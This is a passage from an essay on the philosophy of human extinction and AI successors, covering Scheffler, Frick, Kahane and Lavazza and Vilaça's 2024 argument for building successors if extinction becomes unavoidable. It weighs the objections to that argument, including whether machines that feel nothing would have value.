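| Extra weight for what exists | A new painting wins if it is worth more than | A replacement for humanity wins if it is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| A fixed bonus of 5 | 15 | 105 |
| Half as much again | 15 | 150 |
| Twenty times as much | 200 | 2,000 |

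A fixed bonus of 5 and a weight of 1.5 give the same answer about the painting but different answers about humanity, so our feelings about paintings can't tell us which rule to use for a species. If conscious AI successors would be worth 1,000, as in the earlier calculation, only the largest weight in the table would justify keeping humanity. Anyone who relies on Cohen must either defend a weight that large or deny that the machines' future would be so much better.

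*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers another basis for the bias. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and severing those attachments is painful. This gives us a reason to favour something that someone is attached to over something that nobody is. The stronger the attachment, the larger the gap should have to be. But if the reason rests on people's attachments, it may weaken as those people die. If a population shrank over several centuries while growing fonder of its machines, little of this reason to oppose replacement might remain.

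The most serious objection to Cohen is that his bias depends on which thing came first. If the artist had painted the better picture first, he would have refused to exchange it for the picture worth 10, or for one worth 14. Someone with Cohen's outlook 50,000 years ago would have had a reason to keep the Neanderthals, even if *Homo sapiens* had more to offer. Cohen can accept all this, because people who love what they have do not usually think it was bound to exist, and a mother does not love her son less because she might have had a different one.

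Cohen's bias counts against AI successors that would replace humanity, but not against ones that would join it. Nor does it count against building heirs if humanity is certain to die out anyway, though the loss of humanity would still be a loss. Once conscious machines existed and had value, the bias would also favour keeping them.

### Doomsday and the infertile world

Scheffler asks how the end of humanity would affect people who would not themselves die any sooner. He develops his answer in lectures from 2012, which became the book *Death and the Afterlife* the following year. By "the afterlife" he means the lives other people will lead after one's own death, not personal survival after death, which he does not believe in.

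In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you live out a normal lifespan but know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He thinks few people would say that this did not matter because they would not be there to see it. It follows that we care about more than our own experiences. He also thinks most people would be dismayed at once, without first adding up the joy and suffering that the asteroid would prevent. They would be dismayed partly because everyone they loved who was still alive would die, and partly because everything else they valued would be destroyed too.

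The news would also affect what they did in the meantime. A cancer researcher might see little point in going on, since a cure could be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only for a short time. People might lose interest in reforming institutions or having children. Scheffler grants that people unsurprisingly give up on a goal they know nobody can reach. He finds it more striking that, in ordinary life, researchers happily work towards cures they do not expect to live to see, even though the prospect of everyone else's death would put them off.

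Doomsday kills people we love, so it is hard to tell how much of the dismay is about humanity. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Nobody has to die early, but the species will end with the people already alive. Britain's authoritarian government promises freedom from fear, want and boredom. People lose interest in sex, and the state opens pornography shops to revive it in case fertility returns. Some lavish affection on dolls and pets. The narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but the pleasure comes rarely and feels much like pain.

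Scheffler asks readers to accept only what he calls the *afterlife conjecture*, which is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care about them less. A novel is not evidence that people would react this way, and he does not claim that it is. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, probably for friendship, and possibly for things that never really mattered, such as winning at Monopoly.

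If the conjecture is true, Scheffler concludes, the existence of strangers who have not yet been born matters more to us in one respect than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and we do not regard that as a catastrophe. The infertile world differs only in that no new people will be born, yet it does seem catastrophic. Scheffler mainly means that we depend on future people, because we treat our activities as part of a human history that will continue. He does not claim that we would always make more effort to save them than to save ourselves.

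Scheffler considers whether selfishness could explain the reaction, since the youngest people would grow old with nobody to look after them. He replies that they would still be horrified even if robots could care for them. The reaction could also be mere shock at losing a future people had counted on. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would be no better off, and would lack confidence in their activities from the start. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has observed such a generation.

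A harder problem comes from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. If the end of humanity would make our activities pointless, and humanity will certainly end, perhaps Alvy is right. Scheffler answers that people need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after them, but not for ever. He is not sure there is a reason for this, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years.

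The philosopher Mark Johnston takes this worry further in his review of *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review, comparing life on this view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's activities have value only because the next generation's do, then the last generation's activities have none, so neither do those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours.

This follows only if the dependence is total. Suppose instead that each generation's value is 50 plus half the value of the next generation. The last generation would have 50, the one before it 75, and the one before that 87.5. A generation with nine more to come would have about 99.9 out of a possible 100. On these invented figures, distant extinction gives Alvy almost no reason to skip his homework, but the people in James's novel, who face imminent extinction, still have reason to be miserable. Scheffler's exceptions for friendship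 and pain relief suggest that he too thinks the dependence is partial.

Could AI successors restore the last generation's confidence? In a note, Scheffler imagines a similar case, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears on Earth as humans disappear. He says they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that they would seem just as good as human survivors, partly because they might not give us what he calls a personalised relation to the future, the sense that we would still have a place in the social world after our deaths. This sense makes that world seem more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

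Machines that people had made and taught would have a closer connection with us than a species that came from nowhere, so they should be more of a consolation. How much they consoled us would depend on the activity. One of Scheffler's examples is a historian who loses faith in his research on Bulgarian military history. If AI readers took an interest in it, he might start work again. A cancer researcher would be no better off unless her methods could also help beings who do not get cancer, and people who wanted to raise a child would still not have one.

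Scheffler also describes a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose to die sooner, mainly because he thinks that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people. Good AI companions would weaken that reason. But the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested another version, in which you live to old age among other people and humanity dies out when you die. Anyone who would still give up years of life to prevent humanity's end has a reason beyond avoiding loneliness, and AI companions would not remove that reason.

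### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

Scheffler's argument is about what people would feel, so someone who felt nothing would have little reason to accept it. In *On the Survival of Humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) looks for moral reasons that don't depend on these feelings. He begins by rejecting the argument that humanity should continue because this would add more happy lives.

Many people think that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher John Broome calls this the *intuition of neutrality* and argues that it leads to problems. To use our own example, suppose two people each have a well-being of 6. If adding a third person at 1 is neutral, the population (6, 6, 1) is not worse than (6, 6). The population (6, 5, 3) is better than (6, 6, 1), because its total is higher and it is more equal. So (6, 5, 3) is not worse than (6,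 6) either, even though one of the original people is worse off. The supposedly neutral addition has cancelled out that harm, and Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

Frick accepts that neutrality can be greedy but denies that this refutes it. On his view, two populations of different sizes may be roughly comparable without being exactly equal in value, so adding a person can be neutral without having a value of exactly zero. He also holds that well-being has value on the condition that somebody exists to enjoy it, so we have reason to make people happy but no similar reason to create people who would be happy.

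This removes one argument for AI successors. If extra happy lives give us no reason to create them, a trillion contented machines have no advantage over eight billion humans just because there are more of them. But Frick allows that when two possible outcomes contain the same number of individuals, the one where they are better off is better, even if the individuals are different. A future population of machines with well-being at 5 would then be better in terms of well-being than an equally large population of humans at 3, much as Shiller says. Frick needs another reason if he wants to say that humans should continue even in that case.

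He finds it in what he calls *final value*, the worth a thing has for its own sake. The argument has three premises:

1. Humanity has final value.
2. We respond properly to some valuable things by protecting them, and not by producing as many of them as possible.
3. With things that can last, such as people, species and languages, wanting them to survive is part of valuing them properly.

Frick concludes that we have moral reason to ensure humanity's survival, but he leaves open how strong the reason is and exactly what it requires. The comparison with languages suggests that this reason has limits. We may regret that the last speakers of a language are bringing up their children in another one, but few of us would force them to stop.

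In a note, Frick credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with pointing out an exception to the third premise. Somebody can value a concert properly without wanting it to go on indefinitely, because a concert is something to savour, whereas a language is something to cherish. Human history could be more like the concert, and the length of time it has lasted does not show that it ought to continue. Frick would have to explain why humanity is something to cherish.

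Other critics attack different parts of the argument. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) defends the importance of the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Drawing on Parfit, it argues that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it is not better for her than never existing. If this is right, possible AI beings may also have some claim to exist. Fanciullo's *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* objects to all views that add a value of humanity itself to the value of future people's welfare.

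Another problem with valuing humanity for its own sake is that it seems to give us some reason to keep humanity going even in misery. Owen Clifton makes a related complaint about utilitarianism in an abstract on Queen's University's website. A huge dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a small utopia, yet losing the utopia seems terrible, and much worse than losing the dystopia. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad. That explanation would support AI successors more than Frick's does, since they might reason well.

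On Frick's account, whether AI successors would suffice depends on what counts as humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that he raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer. She adds that people often speak of humanity as if it were a corporate body, separate from its members. If it is one, humanity might admit conscious machines a few at a time and remain the same body, just as a men's college that admits women is still the same college. But if all the college's members died and newcomers moved into the buildings, it would be hard to say that the college had survived. Machines that took over after the last human would be more like those newcomers.

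In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler develops his earlier view into several kinds of reason to care about humanity's survival. People have an interest in it because their own activities depend on it. Many also love humanity, and they value particular things that need future people to sustain them. There is also a kind of reciprocity, since later generations depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for our confidence that what we do is worthwhile. AI successors could meet some of these concerns, for example by looking after the music and science we value. Love is harder to transfer, because a person who loves humanity does not simply want something equally lovable. These reasons are also weaker for anyone who lacks the attachments.

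### What "the human story" could mean

People who want humanity to continue sometimes say they want the human story to go on. The phrase can mean at least four things, and AI successors could continue the story in some of these senses much better than in others.

One reason humanity's continuation might matter is that humanity has projects to finish. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that an early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone, and Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops the idea. This concern differs from the one about lost happiness, since a species could have many happy years ahead and nothing important left to do. Even if Lenman is right that history has no natural shape, and nobody can say when the whole story would be complete, particular projects can still be unfinished, as a half-built bridge is.

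Machines could finish the bridge, a proof or a map of the galaxy, but they could not complete a project that consists in our doing something ourselves. If a runner collapses a mile from the end of a marathon, her friend can't finish it for her. Learning to live together peacefully seems to be a project of this kind, and a peaceful society of machines would not show that humans had managed it.

The story might instead consist of traditions. Scheffler defines these as practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any individual or generation. People who take part can see themselves as looking after something that others will inherit. AI successors could be good custodians of mathematics or chess. Other traditions, such as saying grace before a meal or holding a funeral, depend on having a human body and a human life. Machines would not get hungry,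 and a funeral would mean something different to beings who could restore their dead from a backup.

The continuation of humanity might also mean that we are remembered. Scheffler thinks that many people fear being forgotten, and take comfort in thinking that those who knew them will remember them for a while. Machines could remember far more about each of us than our great-grandchildren will, and unlike an archive they might care about what they remembered. But the comfort Scheffler describes comes largely from relationships that our deaths interrupt. A machine that had known a woman for forty years might give her that comfort, but one that read her letters a thousand years later would be more like a historian studying someone they had never met.

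The last meaning is descent, which is the hardest for AI successors to satisfy. Latin gradually became Italian, Spanish and French as parents passed it on to their children, so there was no day on which it ended. Esperanto also contains a lot of Latin, but one man designed it in the nineteenth century from parts of several languages. Altered biological descendants would be related to us as Italian is to Latin, while an AI that engineers built and trained on human books would be more like Esperanto. An upload is harder to place, since it would continue one person's mind but would not be anybody's child.

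Which future is better can depend on which of these meanings we use. Suppose that in one future human descendants survive a collapse but know nothing about us, and in another no humans remain but machines keep our science, our music and all our names. Humanity continues by descent in the first, while the memory of it and many of its traditions continue in the second. Scheffler hopes that future people will share our most important values, but he also thinks it matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't predict and wouldn't always like.

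## The 2024 argument that AI successors would preserve human value

People who love humanity have a reason to keep it going, but a time may come when nobody can. In their 2024 *Philosophy & Technology* article *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza of the University of Pavia and Murilo Vilaça of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Rio de Janeiro propose responding by building machines that would carry on at least part of what was valuable in humanity. Their argument starts from a disaster, unlike those of Moravec and Minsky, who looked forward to machine heirs.

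### The argument step by step

The human-preserving argument has five premises:

1. Humans collectively have intrinsic value.
2. Human extinction would destroy this value.
3. Some threat of extinction may become impossible to avoid.
4. When we are about to lose something of intrinsic value, we should rescue at least part of that value if we can.
5. AI successors could carry part of it.

It follows that if extinction becomes unavoidable, people should create AI successors.

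The word "collectively" is important. People die every day without humanity losing its value, because others carry on. A rescue could therefore succeed without saving anybody in particular, and a machine could be an heir to humanity without continuing any one person's life.

Extinction would prevent future value but would not erase the value humanity has already realised. Kahane (2013) points out in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* that this past value does not depend on how long humanity lasts. If the last human died tomorrow, Mozart would still have written *The Magic Flute*, and audiences would still have enjoyed it. Machines cannot preserve that past enjoyment and do not need to. Extinction would take away future performances and the people who might have enjoyed them, and machines would have to make up for some of that loss.

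The duty to rescue what one can seems obvious in simple cases. If a museum is on fire and the curator can carry out only one painting in ten, she should carry out that one. Creating AI successors would be more like photographing all ten paintings before she runs. The photographs would keep the composition and some of the colour, but someone who valued the paintings as particular objects, as Cohen would, would still have lost all ten. Even so, nobody would tell the curator not to take the photographs.

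The main strength of Lavazza and Vilaça's argument is that it compares the machines only with an empty planet. The machines could therefore be worth much less than we are and still be worth making, whereas Shiller had to show that artificial lives would go better than human ones. But the machines would have to be worth something, which is harder to show if they feel nothing.

### When the argument applies

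In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) describe a future in which the Earth has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They take no view on whether this is near or far off. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, Erler (2024) mentions runaway climate change and an uncontrollable pandemic as possible causes. A human pandemic does not quite fit the scenario, because it might leave elephants and crows in good health, while an uninhabitable planet would have lost all of its sentient life.

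In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) say that people should keep trying to prevent extinction, with the help of AI, while developing successors as a kind of insurance policy. They see nothing ethically attractive in creating posthumans for its own sake, especially if this puts human life at risk.

Torres linked the 2024 article to "digital eugenics", but Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replied that it recommends neither the extinction of humanity nor its replacement by superior machines. The article assumes from the start that a threat is impending and that people want to do something about it. Vilaça seems to be right. Shiller would end humanity because good machines had become possible, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça would build such machines in response to a threat of extinction. If that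 threat passed, their argument would give no reason for machines to replace humanity.

It also makes mistakes less harmful. If people built successors because scientists wrongly predicted that the Earth would be uninhabitable in 200 years, humanity would still exist, alongside machines it had not needed. This assumes that the machines are safe to live with, and Lavazza and Vilaça accept that safety is as much of a concern for successors as for any AI people might build to save themselves.

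However, people can rarely be certain that a catastrophe is unavoidable until it is close, so they would have to start building AI successors while there was still hope. At that stage the third premise is only that extinction *may* become unavoidable, so the case for starting depends on how likely that is. People could start without giving up on humanity, but they would be designing replacements they hoped never to use.

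### How much humanity matters to the universe

Lavazza and Vilaça take support from the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that a thing's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value in some domain, compared with other things in that domain. A domain can be a village, English literature or the whole universe. On this view, Ben Jonson was an important Elizabethan writer, but he would have been much more important if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson had written the same plays.

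Kahane argues that something is cosmically important if it makes a large difference to the value of the universe as a whole. If only one thing in the universe had intrinsic value, the value of the universe would be the value of that thing. He holds that life on Earth has intrinsic value, so if nothing outside the Earth has any, life on Earth is as important as anything can be, however small the Earth is.

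Williams dismissed the idea of mattering to the universe. Kahane replies that taking the cosmic point of view means taking into account everything of value, wherever it is, not asking what the universe thinks of us.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. The domain is a single century, in which life on Earth is assumed to be worth 100, with 90 from humans and 10 from other animals. The universe is assumed to contain either no other life or 999 more planets like ours. In the last row, all life on Earth has instead died out and left behind AI successors worth 20.

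| | Earth is alone | 999 other living planets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of humanity | 90 | 90 |
| Value of the universe | 100 | 100,000 |
| Humanity's share | 90% | 0.09% |
| Successors' share after all life on Earth has gone | 100% | 0.02% |

If we are alone, even rather poor successors would account for everything of value in the universe during that century, without having to colonise the galaxy. The philosophers David Benatar and Nick Hughes have objected that nothing can be cosmically important without having effects far beyond the Earth. Kahane answers by imagining a device that could change the orbits of distant, lifeless planets. It would give us enormous power, but using it would be pointless because moving the planets would make nothing better or worse. On this view, cosmic importance depends on the difference something makes to value, and a few thousand robots on one dead planet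 could make all of that difference.

This looks like strong support for building successors, but it is weaker than it looks. Humanity is worth 90 in both columns. Kahane insists that importance and value are different properties, and that other people's existence elsewhere cannot change the intrinsic value of what happens here. If extinction would destroy something worth 90, we have the same loss to make up for whether or not anyone lives near Alpha Centauri. (He does suggest that being rare could give us some extra value, as it does with antique statues.)

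The shares also depend on the period we choose. The cosmic scale properly includes all of time, so it would count everything humans did before they died out. If human history had been worth 980 and the successors added 20, the successors would account for 2% of the total.

A bigger problem is that a thing can be important because it is terrible. Kahane gives Hitler as an example of an important person. If the successors suffered and were worth −20, they would be the most important thing in the universe that century and would make the whole universe bad. Kahane's view therefore gives people a reason to be very careful about what they leave behind, but it does not show that they should leave anything.

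Kahane thinks our continued existence would make little difference to the universe if it is full of intelligent life. Nobody knows whether it is, so detecting a radio signal from another civilization could undermine this part of the case for successors. Lavazza and Vilaça would still have their other premises. Human value might still be worth preserving, just as a village has a reason to record its dying language even though there are 7,000 others.

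Kahane says that, from the point of view of the universe, it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they be human. This supports the case for machine successors. But his argument also assumes that nothing else in the universe has much value, which he supports with W. D. Ross's claim that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. That claim may count against unfeeling machines, since people disagree about whether they would have minds in Ross's sense. Kahane writes in places as though being rational might be enough for value, but he also notes a widely held assumption that only sentient things, or perhaps only living things, can have any. On that assumption, if only unfeeling successors remained, the universe would have no value.

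### Copying a person or copying the average

Lavazza and Vilaça would create AI successors by training an artificial system to behave as humans typically do and giving it as much knowledge as possible. They do not want to upload human minds, which they think would be difficult.

One of their models is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is the companion of a seriously ill girl called Josie. An 18Forty essay on the novel explains that Josie's mother has hired an engineer to build a replica of her daughter, which Klara is to inhabit if Josie dies. Klara would first have to study Josie closely enough to learn her mannerisms and memories, and would then "continue Josie".

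In the same way, a humanoid robot could live with somebody for years and learn her memories, her character and the way she tells a joke. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that the robot might be psychologically continuous with her even if it had no experiences. Erler explains how this could make sense. Psychological continuity requires a chain of linked mental states but not an unbroken stream of consciousness, which people don't have anyway. It is controversial whether a belief is just a state that plays a certain role in producing behaviour, but if it is, an unfeeling machine could have beliefs and so could have the next link in someone's chain.

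There is also a practical difficulty, because a robot that learns by watching, as Klara does, will miss whatever a person never says or shows. Klara might notice that Josie always pauses at the bottom of the stairs, but not that Josie is remembering a dream. Moravec's robot surgeon, by contrast, could in principle capture everything.

The Christian Science Monitor's review, *‘Klara and the Sun’*, raises the question behind the mother's plan, which is whether each of us has something that nobody can transfer. The plan never goes ahead, because Josie recovers. Near the end, Klara decides that there was something special about Josie, but that it was in the people who loved her, not in Josie herself. If Klara is right, the method is least suited to the situation that Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind, because a robot that replaced the last girl on Earth would not have a mother to love or reject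 it, as a robot that replaced Josie would.

Lavazza and Vilaça's other model is a robot with average human psychology, which nobody would have to follow around for years. They cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues to show that machines can already come close to this. The study gave ChatGPT-4 a personality questionnaire and standard tasks measuring trust, fairness, cooperation and willingness to take risks. Its answers closely resembled those of people sampled at random from many countries, and it adapted its behaviour to earlier interactions. Later chatbots are far more capable. But the evidence comes from short tasks, so it does not show that a machine that behaves like an ordinary person in a trust game would also keep a promise for fifty years with nobody watching.

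Copying the average can also produce a robot unlike any human. Suppose half of all people would give a stranger nothing and the other half would give ten dollars. A robot with average generosity would give five dollars, which no person would do. A population of robots could avoid this by copying the whole range, but then half of them would give nothing, and human stinginess would be preserved too.

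Lavazza and Vilaça hope that AI successors would lack some of our evolved selfishness and aggression and avoid some of our errors in reasoning. This hope conflicts with the aim of continuing humanity through them. A faithful copy of a jealous girl would be jealous, a robot with average human psychology would be moderately jealous, and one designed to have only our better qualities would not be jealous at all. The last might be the most pleasant company, but it would have the weakest claim to be anyone's continuation, because it would inherit human ideals more than human nature.

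Lavazza and Vilaça also consider partly biological successors, whose minds would combine digital devices with brain organoids, tiny models of the brain grown from human cells. They think this research could help explain consciousness in machines. A successor with living brain tissue might also seem more likely to feel something. But that tissue is carbon-based life, so on a planet where no such life could survive, the machines would have to shelter it from the conditions that had killed us.

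### What machines without feelings would be worth

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that many people think only sentient beings have intrinsic value, but they still believe that successors without experiences would have more than the value of a tool. A tool such as a hammer is valuable because somebody wants to use it. After human extinction, nobody would want anything from these successors, so if they were only tools, they would have no value.

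Lavazza and Vilaça propose a kind of value between the instrumental and the intrinsic, which they describe as instrumental value in relation to something intrinsically valuable. The machines would be witnesses to what humans had done, would behave morally, and might bring new conscious beings into existence. Unlike ordinary tools, they would do this without anyone using them.

Lavazza and Vilaça say that the best AI for saving humanity from extinction would be a "perfect zombie" that blindly carried out orders and had no freedom or consciousness. It would serve humans well but would not preserve the value that humans have. A successor would need its own tendency to protect the human heritage and create new life, because nobody would be left to give it orders.

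It is not obvious how much value the moral behaviour adds. Suppose two robots are crossing a desert, and one shares its charge with the other, whose battery is flat. If people helped each other like this, we would call it kind, partly because being stranded in a desert is horrible. But neither robot minds being stranded. Someone who thinks generosity is good in itself might still value the sharing, while someone who thinks it is good because it helps somebody would see no value in one machine charging another.

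But the robots' moral behaviour could matter later if they eventually created beings that could feel. Those beings would be entirely in the robots' power, as children are in their parents', so it would be extremely important that the robots were already inclined to be gentle.

### Starting conscious life again

The argument therefore depends mostly on the possibility of new conscious life. Lavazza and Vilaça mention two ways it could arise. The successors might develop technology that makes machines conscious, perhaps including themselves. Or they might study the natural processes that first produced conscious life on Earth and repeat them faster.

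The biological route would take a long time. If the planet could not support carbon-based life, the machines would have to repair it, wait for it to recover or go somewhere else. Evolution took billions of years to go from the first cells to animals that could feel. Machines that could maintain themselves might have the time, and they could presumably skip many of the intermediate steps.

Machine consciousness would not need a habitable planet, but an unfeeling engineer would have to work out whether its new machine could feel without ever having felt anything itself. It could read everything humans wrote about pain and compare the machine's workings with records of human brains. But if humans died out before finding a reliable test, their successors would have to find one with no conscious being to check it against. They might wrongly believe machines that said they were happy, and fill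 the planet with them.

To put a rough figure on this kind of value, suppose that the successors have no value in themselves, but that there is a 5% chance they will restart conscious life and that this life would have a value of 100. Their expected value is then 5. If they lost the ability to do research, that chance would fall to zero and so would their expected value, even if they went on sharing their batteries for another million years. The new life would also have to be worth living. Anyone who shares Shiller's view of life in the wild would not want machines to repeat the whole of evolution.

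The argument about new life also supports building a different kind of machine from the argument about human traits. A robot that told jokes like Josie would be no better at restarting biology than one with no sense of humour. If new life matters most, people facing extinction should build machines that excel at biology, give them good instructions about how to treat what they create, and not worry about whether the machines resemble anyone. The beings who eventually appeared might have bodies unlike ours and no interest in human music. By Kahane's standard this would hardly matter, because the universe would contain something valuable again, but it would be a poor result by the human-preserving standard, because so little of humanity would have carried on.

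The two arguments can still support each other. Machines with human curiosity and affection might be more inclined to look for new life and care for it, and they could teach the new beings what humans had known. Something of humanity would then reach conscious minds again after a period when there were none.

### Choosing whom and what to pass on

If the successors are to copy individuals, someone has to decide whose memories and character they will have. A dying civilisation that could build 10,000 robots could copy about one person in 800,000. It might hold a lottery, choose people for their kindness, or let the rich pay, but each method would probably be unpopular with everyone else. Giving the robots an average psychology would avoid choosing between people, but someone would still have to choose between traits, such as whether the robots should be competitive or religious. A devout grandmother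 in Manila might think that machines without faith had failed to inherit what mattered most.

Lavazza and Vilaça call this selection "extremely problematic" because people disagree about morality. They point out that we do not agree on which personal qualities we need even in current emergencies, such as climate change. They propose using machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written in advance. They think this could make the selection more effective and less controversial, and they would like people to explore similar help for decisions before extinction.

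To select traits, an algorithm needs training data and a target, which is a measure of success that it maximizes. Suppose everyone on Earth answers a survey about three possible temperaments for the robots, and engineers simulate how long a colony of each kind would survive. The results in the table are invented.

| Temperament | People who rank it first | Average rating out of 10 | Simulated colonies that last 1,000 years |
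|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 45% | 5 | 70% |
| Generous | 35% | 7 | 50% |
| Cautious | 20% | 6 | 90% |

If the algorithm maximizes first choices, it selects loyal robots. If it maximizes the average rating, it selects generous ones, and if it maximizes survival, it selects cautious ones. Even if the algorithm works perfectly, the outcome depends on the target, which a person has to choose. People who disagreed about whether the robots should be loyal or generous would have the same disagreement about whether to count first choices or average ratings.

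They would also disagree about the data. If engineers used text from the internet, people who post often would have more influence than people who never post. If they used records of how humans have behaved, the data would include a great deal of cruelty. If they removed the cruelty, they would be making a moral choice before the algorithm started.

Machine learning might still help people see that they agree more than they realised, or that their own judgements are inconsistent. People who cannot agree on a result can also sometimes agree on a procedure, as two sisters who both want their mother's piano may agree to toss a coin. But the coin settles the matter only because both accepted it in advance. Everyone would similarly have to accept the algorithm, its data and its target before seeing the result, and anyone who could guess the result would have a reason to object.

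Lavazza and Vilaça concede that machine learning cannot guarantee successors much better than we are, because it would depend on human concepts at every stage, and that no objective "view from nowhere" could supply a universal standard. They reply that humans have made real moral progress without such a standard, and that more powerful tools might speed it up. That is possible, but much of this progress began with people who most of their contemporaries thought were wrong. An algorithm trained on the prevailing opinions of 1700 would probably have selected successors who accepted slavery. To prevent this, its makers would have needed to know already which opinions to distrust.

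The selection would also determine only how the successors began. Lavazza and Vilaça want the machines to have some freedom so that they can cope with a changing environment, but admit that nobody can predict how the machines would then develop or whether their society would be a good one. The successors might improve on a bad choice, but they might also lose the qualities that made a choice good. After 10,000 years, machines that began with our best qualities could have as little in common with us as we have with the people who painted the caves at Lascaux, or much less.

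People could avoid some of the argument by letting each country or religion specify its own share of the 10,000 robots. The variety might also help some of the robots survive conditions nobody had foreseen. But they would all have to live on the same planet, so somebody would still need to decide what to do about a group that wanted its robots to get rid of the others.

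## Objections to the preservation argument and the replies, 2024 to 2026

By the end of April 2024, *Philosophy & Technology* had published two commentaries on Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, one by Alexandre Erler and one by Walter Glannon, with a reply to each. The most damaging objection, in Erler's *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, is that a world of successors that feel nothing may not be worth creating.

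### Writing a novel in your sleep

Erler first considers whether an unfeeling machine's life could go well. Hedonists believe that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Other philosophers think that fulfilled desires, virtue, knowledge, skill and good relationships also make a life better, and an unfeeling machine might have some of these. For example, it could know more astronomy than any human ever has.

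Erler then asks how many of us would want much longer lives if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did. In that state you might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, play the piano superbly, or finish a novel that death would otherwise have interrupted, though neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would want to go on living like this.

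Erler is probably right, but largely because there are no readers. A dying novelist with one chapter left might gladly sleepwalk through another month if her readers could then have the book. The example suggests that much of the value of knowledge and skill comes from somebody experiencing them, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise be worthless. Erler claims only that it is unclear whether they would have substantial value.

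The sleepwalker case is about what would be good for you, but Lavazza and Vilaça are concerned with what would be good for the world, so Erler offers a second case. He imagines a world populated by systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with counterparts in science, morality and culture. They keep advancing their fields, and some are versatile enough to interact with one another, but no conscious being ever notices. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value.

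This world is hard to picture fairly, because anyone who imagines a beautiful chess game that nobody sees is, in a way, watching it. But a program that plays board games is not the most sympathetic example of a successor. Lavazza and Vilaça prefer Klara, the robot in Ishiguro's novel, who gives up a component she needs, hoping that the Sun will cure her friend. Her sacrifice seems much more admirable than a good chess move, but she narrates the novel and appears to be conscious. A robot that gave up the same part without hope or fear would be less moving.

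A few philosophers reject the idea that consciousness matters so much. François Kammerer argued in 2022 that it probably plays no significant part in determining what has value or moral status. Leonard Dung defended its importance, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that Dung's defence has three flaws. If Kammerer is right, a lack of experience would be only a weak objection to machine successors. But their makers would still have to explain what gives them value, in a way that does not also apply to ordinary appliances such as washing machines.

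Erler concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça's argument works best as a case for building *conscious* AI. If the successors could feel and had inherited our better qualities, the value of their world would be much less open to question. People who accept the argument should therefore study how to engineer consciousness in a machine, how to test for it, and what might be wrong with trying, including the danger that machines built in early attempts could suffer.

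### Successors with living brain tissue

Lavazza and Vilaça partly accept this. In their reply to Erler, they repeat that value "in the full sense" would come with conscious life, which the successors might create. They and Erler disagree about the part of humanity's value that unfeeling machines could keep. Erler doubts that it gives us a strong reason to build anything, while Lavazza and Vilaça think it is worth having when the alternative is nothing.

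In the same reply, Lavazza and Vilaça propose hybrids of brain organoids and digital devices. They cite a 2022 paper in which Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that neurons in a dish had learned to act in a simulated game, and they hope that such research will also show how machines could learn better and use less energy.

Hybrids have one advantage in that we know human brain tissue can support experience when arranged the right way, and nobody knows whether silicon can. But the arrangement matters a great deal. The cerebellum contains most of the neurons in the human brain, yet people born without one are conscious. A robot containing a lump of neurons might therefore feel no more than a robot without any.

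The advantage also creates a moral problem. Organoids do little to answer Erler unless they can feel something, and in that case researchers would be experimenting on beings that may be able to suffer and have no way to complain. Lavazza and Vilaça say they are aware of the ethical issues, which Lavazza has written about elsewhere.

### What experts think about conscious machines

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of three books on which beings deserve moral concern, reports that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. This claim gives no probability of sentience. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in anything digital or non-biological.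 The two views are compatible, since people often take a possibility seriously while thinking it unlikely. If Sauchelli's doubt is correct, successors made only of silicon would fail Erler's condition, though hybrids might still meet it.

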